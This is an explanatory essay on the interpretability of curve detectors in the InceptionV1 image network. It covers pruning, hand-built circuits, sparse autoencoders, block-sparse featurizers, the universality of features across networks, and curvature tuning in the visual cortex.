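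Another experiment supports the idea that later units share early filters. One unit in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network to get one circuit that preserved the unit's responses to terriers and another that preserved its responses to cylinders. The two circuits used largely the same first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. As a control, they split the images at random, so that both halves contained terriers and cylinders. The resulting circuits overlapped heavily in every layer, so the earlier divergence must have come from the difference between terriers and cylinders.

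They also took the circle detector whose responses to arcs at different rotations depend on separate weights, and tested it with right-angled corners in the same range of sizes and rotations. The corners lowered the detector's pre-activation across the whole range, which would help it tell circles from squares. They could isolate this inhibition too, and the circuits for two different corner angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels.

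A circuit pruned for one corner also preserved the inhibition from that corner when it was rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°. Hamblin and colleagues suspect this is because sliding one arm of an L produces the same shape as rotating the L by 90°. A circuit that detects horizontal and vertical lines over a range of positions would therefore respond to all four orientations of the corner. The hand-built corner unit can distinguish them because its weights have opposite signs on opposite sides.

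### Writing the weights by hand

Pruning can find a working circuit that nobody understands, because training has already set the weights that remain. Writing the weights from scratch is a harder test of an explanation because every weight needs a reason. *Curve Circuits* takes the main ideas it found in InceptionV1 and uses them to build a small network with no training, which it calls an "artificial artificial neural network". The network's curve units responded to drawn arcs approximately as the learned ones do, across a range of radii and orientations.

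The rebuilt circuit shows that the steps the researchers read from the weights are enough to produce roughly the right tuning. If the diagrams merely looked convincing, it would be hard to explain why a network built from them behaves so much like the original.

A match does not prove that InceptionV1 uses the same method as the hand-built network, because different circuits can have similar tuning. For example, an end-stopped cell with tilted inhibitory inputs also responds to an arch and not to a cup. InceptionV1's learned weights help to distinguish between these circuits, since they contain the excitation along the arc that the hand-built network copies.

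Drawn arcs also can't test how well a copy handles texture. Cammarata traced how shape units in successive layers receive more and more input from texture units. A copy without those inputs could match the original on every drawn arc and still differ from it on photographs.

Some photographs activate unit 379 even though Cammarata labelled them as having no curve. The hand-built units could help to settle whether these photographs contain faint arcs. If they do, a copy that can respond only to contours should fire on them too. If the copy does not fire, unit 379 is probably responding to something else.

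Researchers should fix the copy's weights before seeing the results of any such comparison. They already know the response they want, so they could otherwise adjust the weights until the two maps agree. Broken arcs or partly rounded corners would make a better test if nobody had used them to set the weights.

### Unread weights, chosen examples and months of work

Pruning partly answers the objection to the curve circuit about small weights, because it shows that many connections are unnecessary for a unit's responses. But even half of the kernels behind unit 56 would be 6,432, far more than anyone reads in a diagram. Thirteen kernels were enough for that unit, but units vary so widely that we can't expect the same of others.

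The Circuits researchers said they chose some of their examples for clarity, including the four curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing. These examples can show that readable circuits exist, but estimating how common they are requires random samples. Hamblin and colleagues used random samples, although they measured how well pruning preserved responses, not whether a person could explain the resulting circuits.

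Cammarata has since studied a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that he estimates about 70% have one main meaning, compared with the 1.7% of the model's neurons he had managed to interpret in 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), calls the work important but warns against comparing Cammarata's new figures directly with the old one. The new figures also concern what neurons respond to, which is easier to establish than how their inputs produce the response.

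The effort required is a stronger objection. Studying ten curve detectors took months instead of the planned week. Even at two months for every ten units, explaining InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units would take about 167 years. The best reply is that units don't all need separate explanations, since those in a family, such as the ten curve detectors, use rotated versions of much the same weights. Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, adds that explaining one neuron narrows down the possible explanations of its neighbors. He also expects larger models to be easier to explain in one respect, because their neurons have narrower meanings.

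Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this would guarantee a complete picture. A neuron with an obvious meaning could still have an unexpected role when it fires together with another. The same concern applies to unit 379, because we could correctly describe its response to arcs and still not know how later layers combine that response with others.

Some laboratories that once pursued full accounts have also made them less of a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain models completely towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. He acknowledges that complete accounts have proved difficult, but also gives practical reasons, such as the need to investigate misbehavior in current models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.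 Both teams work mainly on language models far larger than InceptionV1. Their decisions suggest that more time alone would not be enough to extend such accounts to a whole modern model, but they don't count against the account of the ten curve detectors.

### Whether classification depends on shape

A network could have genuine curve detectors and hardly use them to name objects. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and others argued that networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. They used style transfer to give one object the texture of another, then recorded whether people and networks identified the image by its shape or its texture. People mostly chose the shape, while convolutional networks favored the texture.

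Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify several problems with that test:

- The borrowed textures contained contours and other pieces of the second object's shape.
- Texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it for a network to detect.
- People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

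A network that prefers one cue may still need another. It might choose texture over shape when the two conflict, but still fail on ordinary photographs when contours are missing. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one image property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, using 800 photographs from 16 broad categories. They also tested 20 people on the same images.

The researchers disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares. They reduced texture with a filter designed to smooth surfaces while keeping edges sharp. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

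| Viewer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The finer shuffle did by far the most damage to every network. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training can reduce this dependence considerably. The two versions of ResNet-50 are good evidence for the effect of training because they have the same architecture.

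The comparison between shape and texture is less even than the table suggests. By the study's measures, the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left 52% of the texture. The shuffle also adds false straight edges where unrelated squares meet. Part of the gap between 27.6% and 79.5% may therefore arise because the shuffle disturbs the images more than smoothing does. The results are still strong evidence against the idea that these networks recognize objects by texture alone, since intact texture helped the basic ResNet-50 very little after the finer shuffle.

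The photographs were 224 pixels wide, so the coarse squares measured about 75 pixels and the fine ones about 37. An arc with a radius of 60 pixels can turn by about 77° across a coarse square but only about 36° across a fine one, so the finer shuffle would break up most of the arcs that the mixed3b curve detectors prefer. It would also disrupt eyes, fur patterns and anything else wider than a square, so we can't use the drop in accuracy to measure how much curves contribute. Burgert and colleagues also did not test InceptionV1.

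The features the networks relied on depended on their training images. ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on color. Even with the same architecture, curve detectors might matter a great deal for one task and very little for another.

A direct test would be to remove the ten curve detectors from InceptionV1 and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing ten other mixed3b units that are about equally active. A small loss would be hard to interpret, because boundary and double-curve units could supply some of the same information. It would help to repeat the test on photographs cut into small patches and shuffled, which leaves few long arcs. If the network uses the detectors to recognize objects by their contours, removing them should lower accuracy more on intact photographs than on shuffled ones.

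## When a feature is not a single neuron

Some curves have no dedicated neuron in mixed3b. The layer's ten curve detectors leave gaps between their orientations, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues suggest in *Curve Detectors* (2020) that double curve detectors help fill them. A double curve detector's output can't show which of its two arcs is present, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to tell the arcs apart.

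### Superposition

Suppose three neurons respond to four patterns, as in this invented example:

| Pattern | Neuron D | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing arc | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right-facing arc | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corner | 0 | 0 | 1 |

D is a double curve detector. P and Q each respond to one arc and to something unrelated, so they are polysemantic. A later unit can still detect the left-facing arc by computing ReLU(D + P − 1), which gives 1 for that arc and 0 for the other three patterns. ReLU(P − D) detects fur in the same way.

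The scheme fails when patterns occur together. A right-facing arc with fur sets all three neurons to 1, so the unit for left-facing arcs fires by mistake. Such errors are rare if the patterns are rare. Unit 379 fires in 11% of cases, and two independent patterns that common would occur together in only about 1.2% of cases.

This arrangement is called superposition. Each pattern, or feature, corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of neuron activations. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each one to a stated accuracy. Whether features meet this definition can depend on the type of decoder. For example, one neuron can store two rare features as h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ almost perfectly as the features become rarer, but no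 linear decoder can explain more than half of the variance of both.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a layer uses superposition. Suppose two neurons have pre-activations of (0.7, 0.7) for a left-facing arc and (0.7, −0.7) for a right-facing one. The first neuron responds to both arcs, but the two directions are at right angles, so two dimensions hold two features without overlap. Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity, and that how much each cause contributes in trained networks is unknown. The double curve detectors are therefore a reason to look for features that involve several neurons, but they don't show that mixed3b has more features than neurons.

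### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find these directions without knowing the features in advance. It takes the activations of many neurons at one image position, x, and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + c_i)
x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

The number f_i is the strength of feature i, and d_i is its direction. Training adjusts the weights w_i, the directions d_i and the constants c_i and b to minimize

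|x − reconstruction|² + λ · Σ_i f_i(x) · |d_i|

The first term rewards accuracy. The second, called the L1 penalty, penalizes active features, and λ sets how strongly. The layer's neurons don't have to match the features, and there can be many more features than neurons.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the network's first five layers. Three choices kept the computation manageable:

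- The training data contained activations from ten positions per ImageNet photograph, out of 784 in mixed3b. Training went through this sample repeatedly, until it had used 5 billion activation vectors.
- Most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce only small activations. The sampling therefore chose positions with a probability proportional to the size of their activations.
- The SAE for mixed3b used only the branch with 5×5 filters, where most of the curve detectors are, and the one for mixed3a used only the branch with 3×3 filters. Both had eight times as many features as input neurons, which makes 768 for the 96 neurons of the mixed3b branch.

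Because of these choices, the SAEs can't find a feature that combines neurons from different branches. Oversampling strong activations also gives less weight to the weak responses that make up most of a neuron's activity, and the training sample can't show how common a feature is in photographs.

The SAE for mixed3b learned curve features that closely match the known curve neurons, and others at orientations where no curve neuron responds. Gorton tested both kinds with the drawn curves from the original study. The new features fill several gaps in the radial tuning plot.

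Neuron 359, a double curve detector, contributed mainly to three features. Two each respond to one of the neuron's arcs, and the third responds to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

The three-neuron example shows why a larger penalty could have this effect. A left-facing arc gives D = 1 and P = 1. A single feature pointing in that direction needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, to reproduce both values. Using one feature for D and another for P takes a total strength of 2. Both versions reproduce the activations perfectly, but the penalty is 0.59λ larger for the second, and this difference grows with λ.

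This also weakens the evidence that neuron 359 combines two features. The penalty favors separate features whenever two patterns rarely occur together, whether or not later layers treat them separately. To show that the network uses two features, researchers would have to remove one and check that only the later units for its arc respond less.

Other neurons also contribute to more than one feature. One mixed3b neuron that detects boundaries with fur on one side contributes to a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the Circuits researchers could not categorize, contributes to features for brightness gradients, color contrast and complex Gabor patterns.

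Gorton describes *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* as a very early report and presents these results as examples. Gorton believed them to be typical but did not test this systematically, so the examples can't show what share of the features is interpretable or how many polysemantic neurons the method can separate.

A systematic test would also need a control. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions hardly moved from their random starting values. The curve features might have a similar problem. Suppose two neurons prefer orientations 60° apart, and each gives 1 at its own preferred orientation, 0.7 halfway between them and 0.2 at the other's. ReLU(sum − 1.2) then gives 0.2 at the halfway point and 0 at both preferred orientations. This detector fills the gap between the two preferred orientations,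 but it only combines neurons that already responded there. Training an SAE with fixed random directions on the same activations would show how often such detectors appear by chance.

### Group crosscoders

An ordinary SAE doesn't indicate when two of its features detect the same shape at different orientations. The Circuits researchers grouped neurons into families by eye. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) introduced a way to do part of this automatically.

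A crosscoder is an SAE that uses one set of features to reconstruct several sets of activations, such as those of different layers. In a group crosscoder, the sets come from transformed copies of the same image. Gorton used 16 rotations, 22.5° apart, and their 16 mirror images. For each chosen position in mixed3b, Gorton took the activations at the matching point in all 32 copies. A circular mask excludes positions near the edge of the image, where rotation would cause errors.

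The encoder receives only x₀, the activations for the original image, but the decoder has to predict the activations for all 32 versions:

f(x₀) = ReLU(W_e x₀ + b_e)
(x₀, x₁, …, x₃₁) ≈ W_d f(x₀) + b_d

Each feature therefore has 32 blocks of decoder weights, one for each transformation. For a feature that detects an arch, the block for a quarter turn describes how the layer responds to the rotated arch. The loss is the same as before, but with the reconstruction error summed over all 32 versions.

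Comparing the blocks reveals the feature's symmetry. For a line feature, each block resembles the one eight steps later, a half turn away. The blocks of a curve feature match again only after all 16 steps. The method can therefore separate lines from curves without anyone drawing stimuli or choosing labels.

Two features that detect the same shape at different orientations should have nearly the same blocks in a shifted order. Gorton compared every pair of features under all 32 transformations, kept the highest similarity for each pair, and plotted the results on a two-dimensional map. The clusters largely matched the families the Circuits researchers had proposed. In the cluster for divots and corners, the features also ranged from angular to curved. A similar map for an ordinary SAE showed some structure within families but less distinct boundaries between them.

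The comparison is biased toward the crosscoder because its similarity measure treats rotated copies as the same and the SAE's does not. Some of the improvement must come from that choice of measure, and the researchers judged the clusters by eye. The difference between 180° and 360° is better evidence because it appears within single features and doesn't depend on the map.

### Why an autoencoder might split a circle

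The SAE finds curve features that fill the gaps, but it is unclear how many such features there are. If the network represents orientation as a continuous quantity, there may be no correct number, and the SAE may just be dividing the circle of orientations into pieces.

The L1 penalty favors using more directions. Suppose the activations for arcs at all orientations form a circle of radius 1. An SAE could rebuild each point from the two nearest of N evenly spaced directions. The total strength it needs, which determines the L1 penalty, is highest halfway between two directions, where it equals 1/cos(180°/N). This is 1.41 for 4 directions, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. Four directions are enough to reproduce the circle perfectly, but adding more keeps lowering the penalty.

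Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found this behavior when they trained SAEs on points from a circle. The loss kept improving until the SAEs used dozens of features. In a simulation with one such continuous feature among many ordinary ones, an SAE with room for 100 million features learned only 3 million, because the continuous feature took up most of the capacity.

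But when the points also varied in distance from the center, the SAEs stopped dividing the shape much earlier. This matters for curve detectors, whose responses vary greatly in strength as well as orientation. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs trained on real networks have this problem.

### Block-sparse featurizers

*Structuring Sparsity* assumes the continuous case and models a layer's activations as a sum of points from a few manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces. Each manifold lies in a subspace with few dimensions. A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) looks for those subspaces instead of single directions.

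Each block g has b directions, and its code z_g contains b numbers. The version that the study used on InceptionV1, called Grassmannian, keeps the directions within a block at right angles and calculates

z_g = γ · (x · d_g1, …, x · d_gb)

It keeps the k blocks with the largest length |z_g| and sets the others to zero. It then reconstructs x as the sum of the remaining blocks' directions, each multiplied by its entry in z_g. The scale γ is learned and is the same for all blocks.

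This rule limits the number of active blocks but allows any combination of values inside an active block. For a circle in a two-dimensional block, an arc at orientation θ has the code (cos θ, sin θ), whose length is always 1. The length indicates that an arc is present, and the position within the block indicates the arc's orientation. The code has no ReLU because applying one to each number would preserve only the quarter of the circle from 0° to 90°.

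Two other versions learn the encoder separately from the decoder. One keeps the k longest blocks, while the other shortens every block and removes those below a threshold. Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* calls the principle more important than any one of these versions.

They first tested BSFs on artificial data made by adding up known shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Individual blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for an SAE that could use as many directions as the shape required. Because the data exactly matched the assumption behind BSFs, this shows that the method works when the assumption is true, but doesn't show that the assumption is true of InceptionV1.

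### One block for every orientation

In InceptionV1, a single 16-dimensional block responded to drawn curves at every orientation, while each neuron or SAE feature covers only a narrow range.

To see how the block represents orientation, the researchers turned a drawn curve through 360° and split the block's changing output, m(θ), into waves:

m(θ) = average + Σ_ω [p_ω cos(ωθ) + q_ω sin(ωθ)]

The vectors p_ω and q_ω give each wave, or Fourier mode, its direction and size. Mode ω repeats ω times during a full turn.

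| Mode | Share of variance | Repeats after | What it encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 360° | The full orientation, including which way the arc bulges |
| 2 | 18% | 180° | The orientation without the direction of the bulge |
| 3 | 12% | 120° | Finer differences, but the same value for arcs a third of a turn apart |

The higher modes can make individual detectors more selective. Suppose a neuron reads the block in the direction of its preferred arc, and each mode traces a circle. Its response to an arc at an angle Δ from the preferred orientation is then proportional to

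0.59 cos Δ + 0.18 cos 2Δ + 0.12 cos 3Δ

This falls to zero at about 66°, whereas the first mode alone would reach zero at 90°. A narrowly tuned neuron could therefore be one readout of a representation that covers the whole circle.

### What the null baseline rules out

Any response that depends on orientation can be written as a sum of Fourier modes, so finding several modes proves little by itself. Appendix E of *Structuring Sparsity* tests whether noise or the featurizer could have produced the higher modes. It keeps only the first mode of the block's input, replaces everything else with random noise of equal strength, and passes this artificial input through the same trained block. A second check uses the first mode without noise.

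| Share of variance | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Block's response | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First mode only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First mode and noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The second and third modes were more than 300 times stronger in the real response than in the one with noise. They are also present in the raw activations, so the BSF did not create them.

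But the noise changed independently from one orientation to the next, while real tuning curves are smooth. A more demanding baseline would use separate detectors with bell-shaped tuning. If each bell has standard deviation s (in radians), the variance in mode ω is proportional to e^(−ω²s²), whatever the detectors' preferred orientations. For s = 20°, the first four modes contain 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% of the variance, which is close to the raw response in the table. A set of separate curve neurons would therefore produce much the same modes.

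The block's size leaves the same question open. Ten neurons span at most ten dimensions, so a 16-dimensional block has room for all of them. The fact that one block can cover every orientation shows that this description is possible, but not that the network treats orientation as one continuous quantity.

### Three ways to represent a manifold

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examine how ordinary SAEs represent continuous shapes. They distinguish three outcomes:

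- Capture: a small, fixed group of features is active everywhere on the manifold, and their strengths indicate the position.
- Shattering: different features cover different parts, with hardly any overlap.
- Dilution: many features overlap, but no small group accounts for the whole shape.

The tests used artificial data with 48 known shapes and Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. In the artificial data, the outcome depended on how many features the SAE could use at once. In Llama, the features were diluted. For example, the features for calendar years had smooth tuning curves, and some responded to the last digit, so their responses repeated every ten years. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more features than the manifold had dimensions.

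To find groups of features that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was active (s_i = +1) or inactive (s_i = −1), and fitted an Ising model:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_(i<j) J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The term h_i accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling J_ij is positive if two features are active together more often than the rest of the model predicts, and negative if they tend not to be active together. Capture should produce positive couplings, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. In a test with features from three known manifolds, the couplings separated the groups clearly, while comparing the features' directions did not.

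The same measurement would be possible for the curve features in mixed3b, but negative couplings there would be hard to interpret. One position rarely contains arcs at opposite orientations, so even separate detectors for them would have negative couplings. Couplings can show which features form a family, but they cannot show on their own whether the family represents a continuous quantity.

### The case for neurons

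The network applies its ReLU to each neuron separately, and applying it along rotated axes instead would change what the network computes. Neurons are therefore part of the mechanism, whereas the directions in an SAE depend on a second round of training with its own settings.

An explanation based on neurons was also good enough to guide the hand-built curve detectors in *Curve Circuits*, which would be surprising if neurons were arbitrary fragments of features.

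Gaps between preferred orientations don't necessarily mean that information is missing, since later layers can compare the weaker responses of neighboring neurons. But individual neurons are a poor unit for describing the double curve detectors, because the meaning of their responses depends on the activity of other neurons.

### The case for directions

Later layers first compute weighted sums of neuron activations, and each sum measures the activity along one direction. A direction can therefore matter to the network even if no single neuron corresponds to it. Directions are thus a natural way to describe neuron 359, which contributes to two curve features that other neurons help to distinguish.

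Separate directions could also explain the circular arrangement, without orientation being a single continuous feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small models to store correlated features in superposition. The models arranged features by how often they occurred together, so that interference between active features could help instead of causing errors. Curves at neighboring orientations often occur together because a tight arc contains a range of orientations. Separate curve features might form a ring for the same reason, although this experiment used features of text.

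The weakness of treating features as directions is that the features found depend on the method. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every type of SAE has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged, which affects what it can detect. An SAE is designed to find separate directions, so finding them is only weak evidence that the network represents orientation that way.

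### The case for manifolds

Orientation varies continuously, and the responses of curve neurons change smoothly as an arc rotates. A single manifold can describe all these responses without specifying how many curve features exist. It also explains why an SAE's curve features might change between training runs, since different divisions of the same circle can reconstruct it equally well.

Blocks may also describe vision models more compactly. *Structuring Sparsity* reports that on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, BSFs needed fewer bits than SAEs to describe the activations to a fixed accuracy. Part of the saving comes from identifying which features are active, since choosing 8 of 4,096 blocks takes about 81 bits, while choosing 24 of 12,288 separate directions takes about 247. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions overall. The study did not report this comparison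 for the curve block in InceptionV1.

BSFs also build in an assumption, and a block can contain separate features as easily as a smooth curve. The researchers describe the sum of manifolds as a model of neural activity, not a definitive account. Much of this work comes from one company, Goodfire, so it would be useful for an independent group with different assumptions to check it. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* still recommends directions as a practical tool for people who understand their limits.

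### Measurements that could tell them apart

The three descriptions are partly compatible, because the same activations can have tuned neurons, useful directions and a smooth overall shape. They differ in which changes to the activations should affect later layers, and in whether some orientations are special.

One test is to train SAEs of several sizes from different random starting points and record the preferred orientation of every curve feature. If the network has a fixed set of curve features, the same orientations should keep appearing. If it has a continuous representation, the orientations should vary between runs and their number may grow with the size of the SAE. If the number levels off, that would be less informative, because variation in strength can also stop an SAE from dividing a manifold further.

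The Fourier modes allow a more precise test. Suppose the network has separate curve features 36° apart and represents an arc halfway between two of them as an equal mixture. In mode ω, the two features are 36ω degrees apart, so the mixture has a length of cos(18ω°) relative to either one. The first mode would keep 95% of its strength and the third only 59%. In an ideal continuous code, neither would change. Measuring the ratio of the third mode to the first at many orientations would show whether the third weakens at regular intervals, even if the overall response varies.

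Changing the activations would give stronger evidence, because it shows what later layers use. Rotating the block's first mode by an angle α, its second by 2α and its third by 3α, while leaving the rest of the layer unchanged, would turn the represented arc by α. If later layers use the block as a continuous representation, circle and spiral units in mixed4a should then respond as they do to a drawing turned by α, including at angles between the neurons' preferred orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* changed activations within blocks of an image generator, and the generated images varied smoothly, but in InceptionV1 it only measured responses.

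A similar test on neuron 359 can compare the neuron with a direction. Silencing the neuron should weaken later responses to both of its arcs. Subtracting only the direction for the left-facing arc should weaken later responses to that arc and leave responses to the other unchanged. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from any disturbance to the layer. If subtracting the arc's direction has the selective effect and removing random directions doesn't, the direction describes something the network uses that the neuron alone doesn't describe.

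## Looking for the same detectors in other networks and in the brain

Months of work on ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 would explain little beyond that one model from 2014 if no other network had them. Olah and colleagues suspect that different networks form similar features and connect them through similar circuits, an idea they call universality. If the strongest form of universality holds, researchers could catalogue visual features once, in a kind of periodic table, and recognize them in each new network. If universality mostly fails, they would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

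### What would count as a match

The easiest way to compare two networks is to run both on the same photographs and look for pairs of units whose activations rise and fall together. But this can pair units that detect different things. A fur detector and a dog-body detector, for example, would correlate strongly because dogs have fur.

Curves have the same problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs contain an arc at a certain orientation, and 8 of those arcs are the rims of clocks. One network has a unit that outputs 1 for all 10 arcs, and another has a unit that outputs 1 only for the 8 clock rims. The two units' outputs have a correlation of 0.89, but only the first unit would respond to a plain drawn arc.

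Correlation can also understate a real match. Suppose two networks each have ten curve detectors spaced 36° apart, but the second set is rotated by 18° relative to the first. Both networks detect curves in the same way, but no unit has an exact counterpart in the other network. If the tuning curves are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 20°, the closest pairs have a correlation of only about 0.77 over arcs at all orientations.

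Drawn stimuli avoid both mistakes. Researchers can show both networks the same arcs, straight lines and rounded corners, then compare the tuning of one whole family with that of the other.

Units with the same tuning can be wired differently. Olah and colleagues would therefore want to find the same features in several layers of several networks, with the same weight patterns between them. For curve detectors, the pattern to look for is the one in InceptionV1, where early curve units excite later ones of the same orientation along the arc and inhibit those of the opposite orientation.

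### Curve detectors in other image networks

The evidence from 2020 falls well short of this standard. Olah and colleagues show curve detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also report that a couple of low-level features recur in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks they trained themselves, and in models trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs labelled by type of place. *Curve Detectors* reports curve detectors in every vision model the researchers explored in detail.

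They call their evidence for universality "anecdotal", which seems right. They did not measure how closely the detectors' tuning matches across networks or compare the networks' curve circuits, and someone who looks for curves in hundreds of visualizations will probably find some.

Less obvious similarities are more convincing evidence that networks learn the same features. The same four networks have high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. The researchers had not expected such a feature when they found it in InceptionV1. Curve detectors in many models also show combing, a slight preference for lines perpendicular to the arc. A unit doesn't obviously need combing to detect an arc, so its recurrence suggests that these units are alike in more than name.

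The researchers planned three articles on curves, covering the units' behavior, their circuits and a fuller comparison of models. The Distill thread lists the first two but not the third. Distill (2021) announced a hiatus that July.

Curve detectors and other familiar families formed in the network that had to learn 16 rotated copies of half its units. Olah and colleagues treat this as a successful prediction, because people who had misread the units of InceptionV1 would have had little reason to expect the same families in a network built under different rules.

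The network's poor accuracy also suggests that a network doesn't have to classify well to form curve detectors. But the design guarantees that each family covers the circle, with 16 copies spaced 22.5° apart, so the gaps in InceptionV1's family could not occur. The network was also loosely based on InceptionV1 and trained on the same photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about very different architectures.

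Vision transformers are a harder test of universality. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes curve detectors in these networks, so the similarity in tuning extends beyond convolutional networks. The wiring is difficult to compare directly because a transformer moves information between image positions through attention, whose strengths depend on the image, and so has no fixed 5×5 slices of weights like those in mixed3b.

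### Agreement without matching units

Two networks could also agree in their overall weights without having matching units. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, developed a way to measure this. The difficulty is that a unit's weights refer to the units of the previous layer, which differ from one network to the next. Guth and Ménard therefore first find the rotation or reflection A that best turns one network's activations φ(x) into the other's activations φ′(x), by minimizing

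average over images x of |A · φ(x) − φ′(x)|²

If a unit in the next layer of the first network has weights w, a unit with weights A · w does the same job in the second.

For example, suppose the first network has one unit for pattern p and another for pattern q. Ignoring the ReLU, the second network has one unit with activation (p + q)/√2 and another with (p − q)/√2. A later unit that detects p needs weights of (1, 0) in the first network and (0.71, 0.71) in the second. A converts one set of weights into the other.

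After this step, Guth and Ménard compare the covariance of the weights, which describes the directions in which a layer's weights vary most. They start with spatial filters. In a version of VGG-11 with 7×7 filters, the main patterns of variation were nearly the same in every layer after the first. These patterns also stayed much the same with smaller filters, other collections of photographs, and random training labels.

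The researchers then froze ten spatial filters (the five main patterns and their negatives) and trained only the 1×1 weights that mix the resulting grids. This recovered most of the network's performance. Including the negatives makes sense for the same reason that Gabor filters come in pairs of opposite sign.

One score for comparing the 1×1 weights is 0 for a randomly rotated copy of a layer's covariance and 1 for a new sample of units drawn from the same distribution. By this score, the weights were similar in networks with different random starts and in networks trained on different photographs, including two sets of ImageNet classes with no class in common. The similarity decreased toward the last layers, which have to suit the particular classes.

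A network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels had a similarity score of only about 0.2, although two networks trained on different random labels resembled each other closely up to the fifth layer. In the hand-built corner and arch units, the 1×1 weights determine the shape detected by setting which edges each spatial filter reads. Training may need meaningful labels to produce the combinations that detect curves and other particular shapes, but not to produce the spatial filters themselves.

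*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) introduced the alignment method and found that networks with different random starts share the same informative subspaces of weights. These subspaces approach a fixed limit as the networks get wider.

These results fit the view that networks share subspaces instead of individual units, but they can't establish it. A layer with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same covariance as one with weights (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so the measure can't show whether two networks have the same units. Guth and Ménard allow rotations because they suspect that networks differ by more than the order of their units. But the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so training may favor some directions over others.

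For curves, both views could be partly right. Two networks might share one smooth representation of orientation, with the same Fourier modes, but have units at different angles around it, like the two families turned by 18°. One could test this by aligning the curve units of two networks twice, first allowing any rotation and then only a reordering of units. If reordering aligned them almost as well, the networks would share individual units as well as a subspace.

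### Curvature and corners in the visual cortex

Researchers can't read every connection in the brain, so they mostly compare tuning. V1, the primary visual cortex, contains the end-stopped cells that Hubel and Wiesel described, which can mark corners and bends. *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages* fitted Gabor filters with curved stripes to individual neurons. In every brain area the paper covers, including V4, these filters did better than other Gabor models on a score that penalizes extra parameters.

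The best-known measurements of curvature tuning in V4 come from Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor. They showed macaques 51 filled shapes at up to eight rotations each, 362 images in all. Many neurons responded to a particular curvature at a particular place on the outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. For a point on the outline with curvature c at angle a around the shape's center, their model predicts a response proportional to

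exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)

The preferred curvature μ_c is positive for a bulge, negative for a dent and largest for a sharp point. The preferred angle is μ_a, and the two σ's set the width of the neuron's tuning around these two values.

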